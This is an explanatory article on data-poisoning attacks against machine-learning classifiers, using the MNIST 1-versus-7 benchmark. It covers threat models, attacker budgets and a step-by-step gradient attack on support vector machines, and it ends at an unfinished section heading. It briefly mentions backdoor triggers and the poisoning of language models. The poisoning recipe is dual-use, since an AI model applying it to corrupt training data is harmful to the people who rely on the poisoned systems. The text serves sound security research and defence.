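# Data-poisoning attacks on machine learning: threat models, attacker budgets and the 1-versus-7 digit benchmark

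## Data poisoning and the task of telling 1s from 7s

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker adds false examples to the data a machine-learning system learns from, or alters examples already there, so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Getting access to the data is often easy. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) points out that where a system learns from its users, an attacker can inject false examples just by creating an account. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gives the example of malware detection. Security companies gather samples from web repositories and from honeypots (decoy machines that attract attacks), so malware writers can supply part of the training data for the software meant to detect their malware.

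Research on data poisoning is more than a decade old, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows it from simple classifiers to large language models. But researchers worked out many of their exact results, with proofs and worst-case figures, on the small problem of telling a handwritten 1 from a handwritten 7.

### How a bad example moves a boundary

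A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. Nobody writes the rule by hand. A training algorithm searches for the rule that best fits a training set, which is a collection of examples with their correct answers, or labels. Fitting old examples proves little about new ones, so developers hold back a second collection, the test set, and count the mistakes the finished classifier makes there. The share it gets wrong is the test error. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, write it as

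test error = (1/|D_test|) · Σ I[f_θ(x) ≠ y],

where the sum runs over the examples in the test set D_test, x is an input, y its true label, f_θ the classifier with parameters θ, and I[…] equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

All this assumes that the training examples resemble the cases the classifier will later be used on. An attacker can break that assumption. As a toy example, suppose a classifier measures only the amount of ink in the upper left of an image, where a 7 has its bar, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the training set the 1s reach at most 0.2 and the 7s start at 0.6, so the algorithm puts its cutoff in the middle of the gap, at 0.4. Now an attacker adds a single image with a value of 0.5 and the label "1". The gap now runs from 0.5 to 0.6, and the cutoff moves to 0.55. The cutoff still separates all the training images by label, including the attacker's, so a developer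 who checked only the fit to the training set would notice nothing. But the classifier will now misread any future 7 with a value between 0.4 and 0.55, which it would have read correctly before.

Real classifiers use many measurements at once, so the cutoff becomes a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional surface. Researchers call this cutoff the decision boundary.

### Poisoning, evasion and what attackers want

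NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage at which they happen. Poisoning happens during training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, for instance by changing a picture of a stop sign just enough that a vision system classifies it as a speed-limit sign. In the digit task, an evasion attacker alters the pixels of one 7 until the model classifies it as a 1. A poisoning attacker supplies some of the training images and may not need to alter anything afterwards, because the model has learned a misplaced boundary that affects every user until someone retrains it on better data.

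An *indiscriminate* poisoning attack aims to raise the overall test error. For example, a spammer might feed a mail provider so many mislabelled messages that its filter becomes useless and people switch it off. Steinhardt and colleagues compare this kind of attack to denial of service, and security researchers also call it an availability attack. A *targeted* attack aims to change the model's predictions on particular inputs and leave the rest alone. Koh and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a "fake news" classifier to pass every page from one web domain as real news. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) observes that such an attack is harder to detect because overall accuracy hardly drops.

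In a *backdoor* attack, the model works normally until its input contains a chosen trigger. A poisoned digit reader might read everything correctly except images with a small white square in one corner, which it would always call a 7. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) credits a system called BadNets with showing that a few training examples carrying the trigger are enough to implant a backdoor. Backdoors do not fit neatly into the scheme, because the attacker must put the trigger into both the training examples and the test input. According to NIST, they are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both.

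The right measure of an attack's success depends on the attacker's goal. A targeted attack can succeed completely without changing the test error. The classic experiments on 1s and 7s use indiscriminate attacks, for which test error is the natural measure.

### The linear support vector machine

Most of those experiments attack one kind of classifier, the linear support vector machine (SVM). It treats an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel, and holds a list of weights θ of the same length. Multiplying each pixel by its weight and adding up the products gives a score, written ⟨θ,x⟩. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other; let 7 be the positive class, with label y = +1, and 1 the negative class, with y = −1. The boundary is the set of images with a score of exactly zero, and it is flat. (To let the boundary sit away from the origin, it suffices to add one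 extra "pixel" that always equals 1.)

During training the SVM needs a measure of how badly a given θ treats each example. Counting mistakes would work poorly for this, because the count stays constant under small changes to θ and then jumps. The SVM uses the hinge loss instead:

ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ,x⟩).

Take images with only two pixels and the weights θ = (2, −1).

| Pixels x | Label y | Score ⟨θ,x⟩ | Hinge loss |
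|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | +1 (a 7) | 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 | max(0, 1 − 1.5) = 0 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | +1 (a 7) | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | max(0, 1 − 0.4) = 0.6 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | −1 (falsely, a 1) | 1.5 | max(0, 1 + 1.5) = 2.5 |

The image in the top row is far enough onto the correct side of the boundary to have zero loss. The middle image is also on the correct side, but close enough to the boundary to have a small loss. The bottom row repeats the first image with its label flipped, which raises the loss from 0 to 2.5. Any misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss over a set of examples is at least the fraction that the classifier gets wrong. For instance, an average of 0.1 guarantees an error of at most 10% on that set.

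Training then picks the θ that minimises

(λ/2)‖θ‖² + average hinge loss over the training set.

The first term penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to widen the margin between the classes, which is the strip where scores lie between −1 and +1. This strip is 2/‖θ‖ wide, so smaller weights make it wider.

The solution to this problem has a form that explains much about poisoning. With n training points in all, the best weights are

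θ = (1/λn) · Σ aᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with each aᵢ between 0 and 1.

For a point well clear of the margin on its correct side, aᵢ is 0, and the point does not affect the boundary. For a point with a positive loss, aᵢ is 1. Thousands of clear, well-written digits may contribute nothing to the sum, while a mislabelled image that the classifier fails to fit contributes in full. Its contribution also grows with the length of x. Biggio and colleagues illustrated this with two artificial clouds of 25 training points each in a plane. For every position in a square around the clouds, they computed how the SVM would perform if one mislabelled point were placed there. With a flat boundary, moving the point further out could increase the loss without limit, and their search for the worst position ended in a corner of the region they had allowed. For images whose 784 pixel values must all lie between 0 and 1, the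 length of x cannot exceed √784, which is 28.

### The images and the numbers

The digits come from MNIST, a public dataset that LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, describe as good for people who want to try methods on real-world data without much preparation. They assembled it from two NIST collections, one written by US Census Bureau employees and a much messier one written by high-school students. They scaled each digit to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box and centred it in a 28-by-28 grayscale image. Each image therefore has 784 pixels, with values from 0 to 255, where 255 is full ink. Poisoning researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. The full dataset has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. No writer appears in both parts, so familiarity with a particular person's handwriting cannot raise a classifier's test accuracy.

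Keeping only the 1s and 7s leaves 13,007 training images and 2,163 test images. *Image classification using local tensor singular value decompositions* (Newman, Kilmer and Horesh, 2017) lists 6,742 ones and 6,265 sevens for training, and 1,135 ones for testing, which leaves 1,028 test sevens. The classes are thus nearly balanced. A classifier that always predicted "1" would have a test error of about 47.5%, so a classifier that an attack has driven to 40% error is close to useless.

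On clean data, a flat boundary separates 1s from 7s almost perfectly, but it is much less accurate on all ten digits. Koh and colleagues measured a test error of 0.7% for a linear SVM on 1s and 7s with λ = 0.01, or about 15 wrong images out of 2,163. Their SVM for all ten digits had a 7.5% error rate, and the MNIST website lists 12% for a plain linear classifier.

### Why this pair, and where it came from

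For most purposes such a task is a toy. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) reports that researchers widely consider even the full MNIST "too easy" for today's work. For the study of poisoning the ease has its uses. With two classes there is only one boundary to follow, and with a clean error under 1%, nearly all of the error that appears after an attack must come from the attack. (Whether a task with such well-separated classes is also unusually hard to poison is a fair worry, and Steinhardt and colleagues did find that vulnerability differs greatly between datasets.)

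Speed also matters. To find a damaging image, Biggio and colleagues changed an image in many tiny steps and recomputed the SVM after each one, using an incremental method that updates the previous solution. This takes little computation for a linear classifier with 784 weights. Koh and colleagues had to exclude a film-review dataset with 25,000 training examples and 89,527 features from one experiment because the attack ran too slowly on it.

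Biggio and colleagues said they used digits because pictures give an attack a "semantic meaning" that people can see by looking at the poisoned image. Their attack started with a 7 labelled "1" and gradually straightened its lower stroke until the digit resembled a 1. Poisoned digits are also easier to produce than poisoned text. Any list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1 is a valid image, but an attacker who has computed the ideal word counts for a poisoned email still has to write an email that contains those words.

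Testing on pairs of digits predates this work and comes from research on failures at test time, not during training. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) wanted classifiers that would keep working when parts of the input went missing, as when pixels in a camera die. They trained on intact digits, 50 images of each, and then deleted up to 150 pixels from the test images. To get hard cases, they kept only pairs on which an ordinary SVM made more than 5% errors. Twelve pairs qualified, including 4 and 9, 3 and 5, and 8 and 9. The pair 1 and 7 was not among them, presumably because it was too easy.

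Six years later Biggio and colleagues cited that paper as their model for working with two digits at a time, but they dropped the requirement that the pair be difficult. They chose 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0, of which only the 8 and 9 had been among the original twelve. They trained on just 100 randomly chosen images, so one poisoned image could do serious damage. Steinhardt and colleagues adopted the 1-versus-7 pair from them in 2017 but used all 13,007 training images, and Koh and colleagues kept to that larger version. The two versions share a name and a test set, but one added image amounts to 1% of the small training set and less than 0.01% of the large one. Their error rates therefore cannot be compared without allowing for this difference.

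## What a poisoning threat model specifies

Studies of the 1-versus-7 task differ in their assumptions, including the size of the training set, whether the attacker sees the test images, and whether the defender filters the data before training. Without knowing these assumptions, it is hard to interpret a report that an attack succeeded or that a classifier withstood it. Security researchers call a statement of them a threat model.

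*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, defines a threat model by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Capability covers what the attacker may do to the data and the rules the altered data must still obey. Once these are specified, finding the best attack is an optimisation problem, and the solution is the permitted manipulation that best serves the attacker's goal. A poisoning study also has to state how many points the attacker controls, what the defender does about them, and the order in which the two sides act.

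### The attacker's goal

Besides separating targeted from indiscriminate attacks, Biggio and Roli sort the attacker's goals by the kind of damage: a loss of availability, an integrity violation (getting something past a system that otherwise keeps working) or a privacy violation (extracting private information). They also distinguish attackers who want any wrong answer from those who want a specific one. With ten digits, the first kind of attacker wants a 7 read as anything but a 7, while the second might want it read as a 1. With two digits, there is only one wrong answer, so the distinction disappears.

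The goal also has to name a quantity. The attacker of Koh and colleagues wants to maximise the test error, and the attacker of Steinhardt and colleagues the average hinge loss on new data. The two usually rise together, but they need not. If every test image had a score of 0.5 on the correct side of the boundary, the average hinge loss would be 0.5 and the test error zero. So an attack can raise the loss considerably without causing a single mistake. (Koh and colleagues themselves switch to the hinge loss when they compute their attacks, for the same reason that the SVM trains on it.)

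An attacker can also target a single image. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, consider an attacker who wants to change the label a classifier gives one particular test image. Their classifier is a decision tree, which sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain pixel is darker than some value. With this goal, the same model can be safe for some test images and unsafe for others.

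### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the features (for digits, the pixels), the learning algorithm together with the loss it minimises, and the trained parameters. A *white-box* attacker knows all four. A *gray-box* attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but has to collect other data from a similar source, train a stand-in classifier on them, and design the attack against the stand-in. A *black-box* attacker has no detailed knowledge of any of the four and can only send the system inputs and look at its outputs. Biggio and Roli add that even this attacker knows something about the system. For example, anyone attacking a classifier of animal pictures knows that it was trained on animal pictures and that its inputs are pixels.

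For poisoning it also matters whether the attacker knows the test data. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, use this to sort indiscriminate attacks into three levels:

- With *perfect knowledge*, the attacker has the training data, the test data, the model and the training procedure.
- In a *training-only* attack, the attacker has all of these except the test data.
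- In a *training-data-only* attack, the attacker has the training data and nothing else. Simple label flipping needs no more than that.

Biggio and colleagues work at the training-only level. Their attacker knows the 100 training images and the algorithm but never sees the test set, and measures the damage on a separate validation set of 500 images. Lu and colleagues put Koh and colleagues at the same level, but Koh and colleagues give the attacker the test set in their problem statement, and they used it to choose the step size of one attack.

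For an indiscriminate attack, this advantage is probably smaller than it sounds, because the attacker wants errors on digits in general and a fresh sample of digits from the same source is a good substitute for the test set. For a targeted attack, assuming that the attacker knows the test inputs adds nothing, because the attacker picks them. For example, someone who wants one web domain to pass as real news already knows which domain it is, although the defender doesn't.

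Threat models also differ in how much the attacker knows about the defence. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defender's whole algorithm, including the filter. Koh and colleagues test each attack against five filters, one at a time, because a real attacker may not know which filter is in use. They count an attack as successful only if it raises the error substantially against all five. Their attacker does, however, know λ, the strength of the SVM's penalty on large weights, which the defender has chosen using clean data. They admit that a real defender would have to choose λ using the mix of clean and poisoned data.

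### Is a fully informed attacker realistic?

Steinhardt and colleagues concede that their assumption may seem generous to the attacker. They defend it with a principle from the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system's security should not depend on secrecy. They add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. Koh and colleagues grant that real attackers may lack some of this information, but they want defenders to be safe even against attackers who have it.

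Biggio and Roli recount a case from work on evasion that shows the danger of testing against an attacker who knows too little. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it with the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of. Only 0.025% of the malicious files evaded a version with a curved decision boundary. They thought the curved boundary made the detector robust, but their attack suited flat boundaries and was too simple for curved ones. Biggio and others then developed attacks that follow the gradient of the curved classifier, and Šrndić and Laskov later used this method to show that such PDF detectors were vulnerable.

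The objection to assuming that an attacker knows the training set is that hardly anyone outside the organisation has it. Biggio and colleagues make this assumption but call it "generally, an unrealistic assumption" and suggest that a real attacker could use surrogate data from the same distribution. Lu and colleagues do not assume perfect knowledge in their own experiments because test data are often proprietary.

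The strength of the objection depends on the claim. A classifier that withstands every attack by someone who knows everything also withstands every attack by someone who knows less and has the same budget, so it makes sense to assume a fully informed attacker when claiming that a classifier is safe. The same assumption provides weaker evidence of danger, because a fully informed attacker who ruins a classifier has shown that damaging points exist, but not that an outsider could find them. Experiments on the 1-versus-7 task can't settle that by themselves, since the training images are public and any attacker can see them.

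### What the attacker may do to the data

Most studies of the digits let the attacker only add points. Steinhardt and colleagues justify this by noting that systems constantly collect new data, such as product reviews and insurance claims, whereas an attacker would have to break in to change a record the defender already holds. Lu and colleagues agree that adding points is more realistic, but they mention a setting where altering existing data is natural. People who publish pictures may want to stop others from training on them, and can slightly alter every picture before releasing it, producing what researchers call *unlearnable examples*. Here the "attacker" owns the data and may alter all of it.

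Flipping the labels of some training images is a stronger attack than adding the same number of mislabelled copies, because each flip also removes a correct example. Suppose the training set contains 100 nearly identical 7s. If the attacker adds ten copies labelled "1", there are 100 correct labels and ten false ones. If the attacker instead flips ten of the existing labels, there are 90 correct labels and ten false ones. The comparison assumes that added images must be copies. An attacker who may add any image has options that label flipping does not offer.

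Studies that let the attacker add points usually let the attacker label them too. Biggio and colleagues call this an important practical limitation. If a spam filter learns from its users' judgements, an attacker can send any message but cannot decide whether recipients mark it as spam, so the attacker would have to write messages that people label in the way the attack requires. In a *clean-label* attack, such as the one by Lu and colleagues, the attacker changes only the content and leaves the labels as they are.

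Attackers can also delete training points or have someone else delete them. The same mathematics applies when people ask a company to remove their data, and recent work on proofs treats both cases together.

### Which inputs count as valid

An added point must be something the system would accept as input. Malware must still do harm after the attacker alters it, and a word count must be a non-negative integer. For MNIST, Koh and colleagues require every pixel to lie between 0 and 1, and their defender discards any image that breaks this rule. They do not require the image to look like a digit. They consider datasets too large for people to inspect, so a poisoned point may look plainly wrong to a human as long as it passes the automatic filter.

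Steinhardt and colleagues were more permissive. In their image experiments they ignored the limits on pixel values "for simplicity", so their attacker could use an image with negative ink, or with more ink than full black. An upper limit on the damage remains valid if the pixel limits are restored, because the attacker then has fewer options, but a successful attack might no longer work.

The rules for valid inputs and the defender's filter both exclude points, so researchers combine them into one *feasible set*, F. An image-label pair (x, y) belongs to F if the image is valid and the filter accepts it with that label. The label matters because a clean 7 that looks normal among the 7s can look very strange among the 1s.

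### The add-only game

Steinhardt and colleagues put these parts together as a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. Nature draws n examples from the true distribution of the data. They form the clean training set D_c.
2. The attacker looks at D_c and chooses a set D_p of εn poisoned points. The number ε, between 0 and 1, measures the attacker's resources.
3. The defender receives the two sets mixed together, discards whatever lies outside F, and trains on the rest. The resulting weights are θ̂.
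4. The defender pays the average loss of θ̂ on new examples from the true distribution. The attacker wants this loss to be high and the defender wants it to be low.

In symbols, the defender computes

θ̂ = the θ that minimises Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in (D_c ∪ D_p) ∩ F,

and the attacker picks the D_p that makes the test loss of θ̂ as large as possible.

For the digits with ε = 0.03, the game starts with 13,007 genuine images of 1s and 7s. The attacker studies them, produces 390 more images and chooses their labels. The defender sees all 13,397 images but doesn't know which ones the attacker added. The filter may remove some of the 390, and it will probably remove some genuine digits too, perhaps a badly written 7 that lies far from the others. The trained classifier is then tested on digits that neither the attacker nor the defender has altered.

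The poisoned points influence the test loss only through θ̂, which the defender finds by a minimisation over thousands of points. To judge a candidate set D_p exactly, the attacker therefore has to work out what the defender would learn from it. This makes the attacker's problem bilevel, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another, and most methods for attacking classifiers are ways to avoid the heavy computation this requires.

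### From fractions to counts

In this game ε is a fraction of the *clean* data, so it overstates the share of poison in the defender's training set. With n clean points and εn poisoned ones, that share is ε/(1 + ε). The gap is negligible when ε is small but becomes considerable as ε grows.

| Clean images | ε | Added points | Resulting training set | Share that is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
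| 13,007 | 0.5% | 65 | 13,072 | 0.5% |
| 13,007 | 3% | 390 | 13,397 | 2.9% |
| 13,007 | 5% | 650 | 13,657 | 4.8% |
| 13,007 | 30% | 3,902 | 16,909 | 23.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 101 | 1.0% |

Koh and colleagues keep the poisoned fraction at or below 3% in nearly all their experiments, because real attackers may control only a small part of the data. Steinhardt and colleagues allowed 30%, which Koh and colleagues consider less realistic. Since 1% can mean one image or 130, depending on the version of the task, experiments are needed to show whether the fraction or the number of poisoned images better predicts an attack's success.

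The defender also has a kind of budget. Koh and colleagues' filters discard the most suspicious 5% of each class. At ε = 3%, that is about 670 of the 13,397 images, more than the attacker has added. An ideal filter could therefore remove every poisoned image, as long as the attacker split them evenly between the classes.

Biggio and Roli recommend testing a classifier at a range of attack budgets and plotting its performance against the budget, a plot they call a security evaluation curve. Comparing two classifiers at a single budget can mislead, because the one that is more accurate on clean data may lose accuracy faster as the budget grows.

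### Points that are already inside

A defender rarely has a clean set to start from. The more usual worry is that some of the data at hand may already be malicious, and nobody knows which. Drews and colleagues define the budget from this point of view. Let T be the training set as the defender finds it, and suppose the attacker has contributed at most n of its points. The clean set must then be T with up to n points taken out, so the possible clean sets are

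Δₙ(T) = { T′ ⊆ T : |T \ T′| ≤ n },

where T \ T′ is the set of points that are in T but not in T′. A prediction on an input x is robust if training on every T′ in Δₙ(T) gives the same label for x as training on T itself. One of those sets is the true clean one, so if they all agree, the malicious points made no difference to this prediction.

With 13 training points and n = 2, there are 78 ways to remove two points, 13 ways to remove one, and one way to remove none, so a defender could train 92 trees and compare them. With the 13,007 digits, there are more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible sets for n = 64 and about 10⁴³² for n = 192. No computer can go through them one by one. Drews and colleagues developed a way to reason about all of them at once.

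These budgets are fractions of the observed set, so 64 of 13,007 points is 0.5% and 192 is 1.5%. In the add-only game, ε is a fraction of the clean points, so a share s of the observed set corresponds to ε = s/(1 − s). For 192 points, ε is still 1.5%, but if half of the observed points were malicious, ε would be 100%.

A more important difference is what a guarantee covers. In the add-only game, the attacker may add any feasible image to a known clean set, so there are infinitely many attacks to rule out. In the setting of Drews and colleagues, the number of cases is finite, though enormous, because the suspect points are already in the training set. A proof for n = 64 on the ordinary MNIST images establishes that if up to 64 of these 13,007 images had been planted, they would not have changed the prediction, but it doesn't rule out that adding 64 new images could change it.

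### Label flips, small changes and replacements

Recent work on proofs of robustness has brought the various actions into common definitions. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, describe a *bounded* attacker by five numbers. The attacker may choose up to n training points and may replace each chosen pair (x, y) by a pair (x̃, ỹ) with

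‖x̃ − x‖ₚ ≤ r and ‖ỹ − y‖_q ≤ ν.

Here r limits the change to the features and ν the change to the label, while p and q determine how to measure those changes. (The paper writes ε for r, which is easy to confuse with the fraction of added points.) The choice of p makes a large difference. With p = ∞, the limit applies to each pixel separately. If r is 0.1, all 784 pixels may change by 0.1, which moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. With p = 2, the limit applies to that straight-line distance, so an r of 0.1 allows a change of 0.1 in a single pixel, or of less than 0.004 in every pixel.

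Label flips are a special case. When q = 0, the measure is 1 if the label has changed and 0 otherwise, so ν = 1 permits a flip and ν = 0 forbids it. An attacker with r = 0 and ν = 1 can flip up to n labels but change nothing else. When ν = 0, r is small and n is the size of the dataset, the result resembles the unlearnable examples, where every image changes slightly and no label changes. The budget in this model therefore includes both how many points the attacker can change and how far each can move.

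The same paper also defines an *unbounded* attacker, who may add or remove up to n points without any limit on what the added points look like. A year later Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, organised the possibilities into three sets. Writing D for the original data, S for a set of removed points and S̃ for a set of new ones, they are:

- *bounded manipulation*, in which up to n points change within the limits above;
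- *removal*, D̃ = D \ S, with |S| ≤ n;
- *replacement*, D̃ = (D \ S) ∪ S̃, with |S| = |S̃| ≤ n.

Sosnin and colleagues use the same formula for removal as Drews and colleagues, who take points out to undo an attack that may have happened. Sosnin and colleagues instead use removal to represent people withdrawing their data, and ask how much the model would change as a result. They use replacement both for attackers who substitute malicious points and for privacy guarantees, which concern the effect of exchanging one person's record for another's.

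Replacement keeps the size of the dataset constant, so a given number of poisoned images makes up a larger share of it than if they were added. If an attacker adds 3,902 images to the 13,007 digits, 23% of the training set is poisoned, and there are 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. If the attacker replaces 3,902 of the digits instead, 30% is poisoned, only 9,105 clean images remain, and there are 43 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. A paper that reports "30% poisoning" could mean either case.

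A threat model must also specify what the attacker cannot influence. Sosnin and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the order of the training examples, the starting values of the parameters or settings such as the learning rate, and they state that their guarantees hold only under these assumptions. For a linear SVM with a penalty on large weights, order and starting values do not matter, because the training problem has a single best solution. A neural network trained in small steps can reach different solutions depending on both, so the first two assumptions exclude real possibilities for it. The assumption about settings is relevant to both kinds of model. Koh and colleagues also put one setting beyond the attacker's reach when they let the defender choose λ on clean data.

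### Who moves first

Lu and colleagues describe poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader acts and a follower responds. Usually the attacker leads by supplying the data and the defender follows by training on them. Lu and colleagues also consider the reverse order, and regard both as realistic, depending on how aware the defender is of poisoning.

Moving second is an advantage. Suppose the defender can choose between models A and B, and the attacker between poisoned sets P and Q. Model A has a loss of 0.1 with P and 0.5 with Q, while model B has 0.5 with P and 0.1 with Q. If the attacker goes first, the defender picks the model that suits the poison, and the loss is 0.1. If the defender goes first, the attacker picks the poison that suits the model, and the loss is 0.5. In general,

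max over D_p of min over θ ≤ min over θ of max over D_p,

where both sides refer to the same loss. A defender who had really fixed the weights in advance would be immune until the next round of training. The right-hand side is useful all the same, because it can be easier to compute and can never understate what the attacker achieves on the left.

The inequality requires both players to care about the same quantity, which is only approximately true in poisoning. Koh and colleagues call their setting a zero-sum game because any increase in test error helps the attacker and hurts the defender equally. But the defender has no access to the test error during training, and instead minimises the loss on the training set, including the poisoned points. Lu and colleagues therefore treat the game as non-zero-sum, with the attacker maximising the loss on clean validation data and the defender minimising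 a different loss on the mix of clean and poisoned training data.

The order of moves also matters for the filter. Steinhardt and colleagues call a defence *fixed* if the poisoned data cannot affect the feasible set. Examples are a text classifier that accepts only documents made up of words from an approved list, and an *oracle*, a filter that knows the true average 1 and the true average 7. Nobody could build an oracle, but it is a useful test case because an attack that succeeds even against an oracle is cause for worry. A *data-dependent* defence estimates what is normal from the incoming data, including the attacker's, so the attacker moves before the filter exists and can try to shift that estimate. Most defences that people can deploy are data-dependent.

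### The assumptions behind the main studies

The studies in the table below all classify 1s against 7s. Where a survey and an original paper disagree, the entries follow the original. The survey table of Lu and colleagues lists 60,000 training and 10,000 test images for the 2017 study by Steinhardt and colleagues, but those figures cover all ten digits. The 2017 paper reports 13,007 training images, so a 30% budget is 3,902 images rather than 18,000. The same survey lists 500 test images for the study by Biggio and colleagues, but those were the attacker's validation images.

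| Study | Attacker's goal | Attacker's knowledge | Permitted action | Budget | Training images | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Raise the test error | Training data and algorithm; own validation images, not the test set | Add images of one class with chosen labels | 1 point (1%), then several | 100 | None |
| Steinhardt and colleagues, fixed filter | Raise the test loss | Clean training data, algorithm and filter | Add points with any label; pixel limits ignored | Up to 30% (3,902) | 13,007 | Oracle filter that knows the true class averages |
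| Steinhardt and colleagues, data-dependent filter | Raise the test loss | Clean training data, algorithm and filter | Add points with any label | Up to 30% (3,902) | 13,007 | Filter that estimates the class averages from the mixed data |
| Koh and colleagues | Raise the test error | Clean training data, test data and training procedure; not which filter is in use | Add points with any label and pixels between 0 and 1 | 0.5% to 3% (65 to 390); one test at 30% | 13,007 | One of five filters, each removing 5% of each class |
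| Drews and colleagues | Change the prediction on one image (100 test images tried) | No limit, since the proof must cover every case | Have added points that are now in the observed set | From 1 point upwards, including 64 (0.5%) and 192 (1.5%) | 13,007 | None; ordinary decision-tree training |

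## Attacking an undefended support vector machine

The attack by Biggio and colleagues assumes a defender who takes no precautions and trains the SVM on every image received. The attacker knows the training images and the algorithm, and may add one image. The attacker picks a label for it, such as "1", keeps that label fixed, and searches for the image that, when added to the training set with that label, makes the retrained SVM misclassify as many new digits as possible.

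### A training problem inside an attack problem

Write x_c for the added image and y_c for its label. To judge a candidate image, the attacker needs a validation set, which is a set of correctly labelled digits that the SVM does not train on. The attacker then chooses x_c to maximise

L(x_c) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ f(xₖ)),

the total hinge loss on the validation images. Here f(x) = ⟨w,x⟩ + b is the score that the SVM gives an image after training on the clean images plus x_c. Its weights w and offset b come from a second problem, the defender's training, which minimises

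½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

over all the training images, including the attacker's. The constant C sets the price of a badly fitted training point. It expresses the same trade-off as the λ of the earlier formula, since λ = 1/(Cn) for n training points. With C = 1 and 101 points, λ is about 0.01, which is also the value that Koh and colleagues used on the full dataset.

This is a bilevel problem like the one in the add-only game, since x_c affects L only through the w and b that the SVM learns. An attacker could find the best small change by brightening one pixel slightly and retraining, darkening it and retraining again, then doing the same for every other pixel. With 784 pixels, one small step takes 1,568 training runs. Finding the best possible image is also hard in general. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes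 that even the simplest bilevel problems, with a linear problem at each level, are NP-hard, so no known method solves all of them quickly.

Biggio and colleagues use gradient ascent, which starts from some image and repeatedly makes the small change that raises L fastest. L can have many separate peaks, and the search may end on one that isn't the highest, so they settle for a good image instead of the best one.

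### The steps of the attack

1. Train the SVM on the clean images.
2. Copy an image from the class under attack, for instance a 7, and label the copy "1".
3. Retrain the SVM with the copy included, starting from the previous solution to save time.
4. Calculate the direction u, a list of 784 pixel changes scaled to length 1, in which a small movement of x_c raises L fastest.
5. Replace x_c by x_c + t·u, where t is a small constant.
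6. Go back to step 3, and stop once the rise in L falls below a chosen threshold.

The starting point in step 2 need not be a copy of a real digit, but the SVM must fail to fit it. If the point lies too close to the class named on its label, the SVM may classify it comfortably as labelled. The point then drops out of the sum that makes up w, so moving it slightly no longer changes the SVM, and the search stalls.

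### How the trained SVM responds

Step 4 replaces the 1,568 training runs with a calculation. It relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are the equations and inequalities that any solution of the training problem must satisfy. As before, the weights are a sum over the training points, w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, where each coefficient αᵢ now lies between 0 and C. Let gᵢ = yᵢ f(xᵢ) − 1, which is positive for a point safely beyond the margin on its correct side. The KKT conditions sort the training points into three groups:

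| Group | Position | gᵢ | αᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve points | Beyond the margin, on the correct side | Positive | 0 |
| Margin support vectors | Exactly on the edge of the margin | 0 | Between 0 and C |
| Error support vectors | Inside the margin or on the wrong side | Negative | C |

The coefficients of the 7s must also add up to the same total as those of the 1s, so that Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0.

Now let x_c move by a tiny amount, and assume that no point changes group. The reserve points keep their coefficient of 0, and the error support vectors, normally including x_c, keep theirs of C. Only b and the coefficients of the margin support vectors can change. They must change in such a way that every margin support vector stays on the margin and the two totals stay equal:

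Q_ss ∂α + α_c ∂Q_sc + y_s ∂b = 0 and y_sᵀ ∂α = 0.

The symbol ∂ stands for the rate of change as x_c moves. Q contains the products yᵢ yⱼ ⟨xᵢ,xⱼ⟩ for pairs of points, where s runs over the margin support vectors and c is the attacker's point. There are as many equations as unknowns, so the attacker can solve them for ∂α and ∂b without retraining anything. The effect on validation image k is then

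∂gₖ = α_c ∂Q_kc + Q_ks ∂α + yₖ ∂b.

The term α_c ∂Q_kc is the direct effect of altering x_c, which changes w because x_c is one of the images that make up w. The term Q_ks ∂α comes from the margin support vectors, whose coefficients adjust to keep them on the margin, and yₖ ∂b comes from the shift in the offset. When image k has a positive loss, that loss equals −gₖ, so the slope of L is −Σ ∂gₖ, summed over the validation images with a positive loss. (The final formula in the 2012 paper lacks the minus sign, so it gives the slope of g instead of the loss.) Images scored safely beyond the margin add nothing to the sum, because a tiny movement of x_c leaves their loss at zero.

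For a flat boundary, each margin support vector has to keep its score, so w cannot change along a line joining two of them. The margin support vectors cancel the effect of any movement of x_c along such lines. The rest of the movement, which is at right angles to all of these lines, is multiplied by α_c y_c and added to w.

### Four points in a plane

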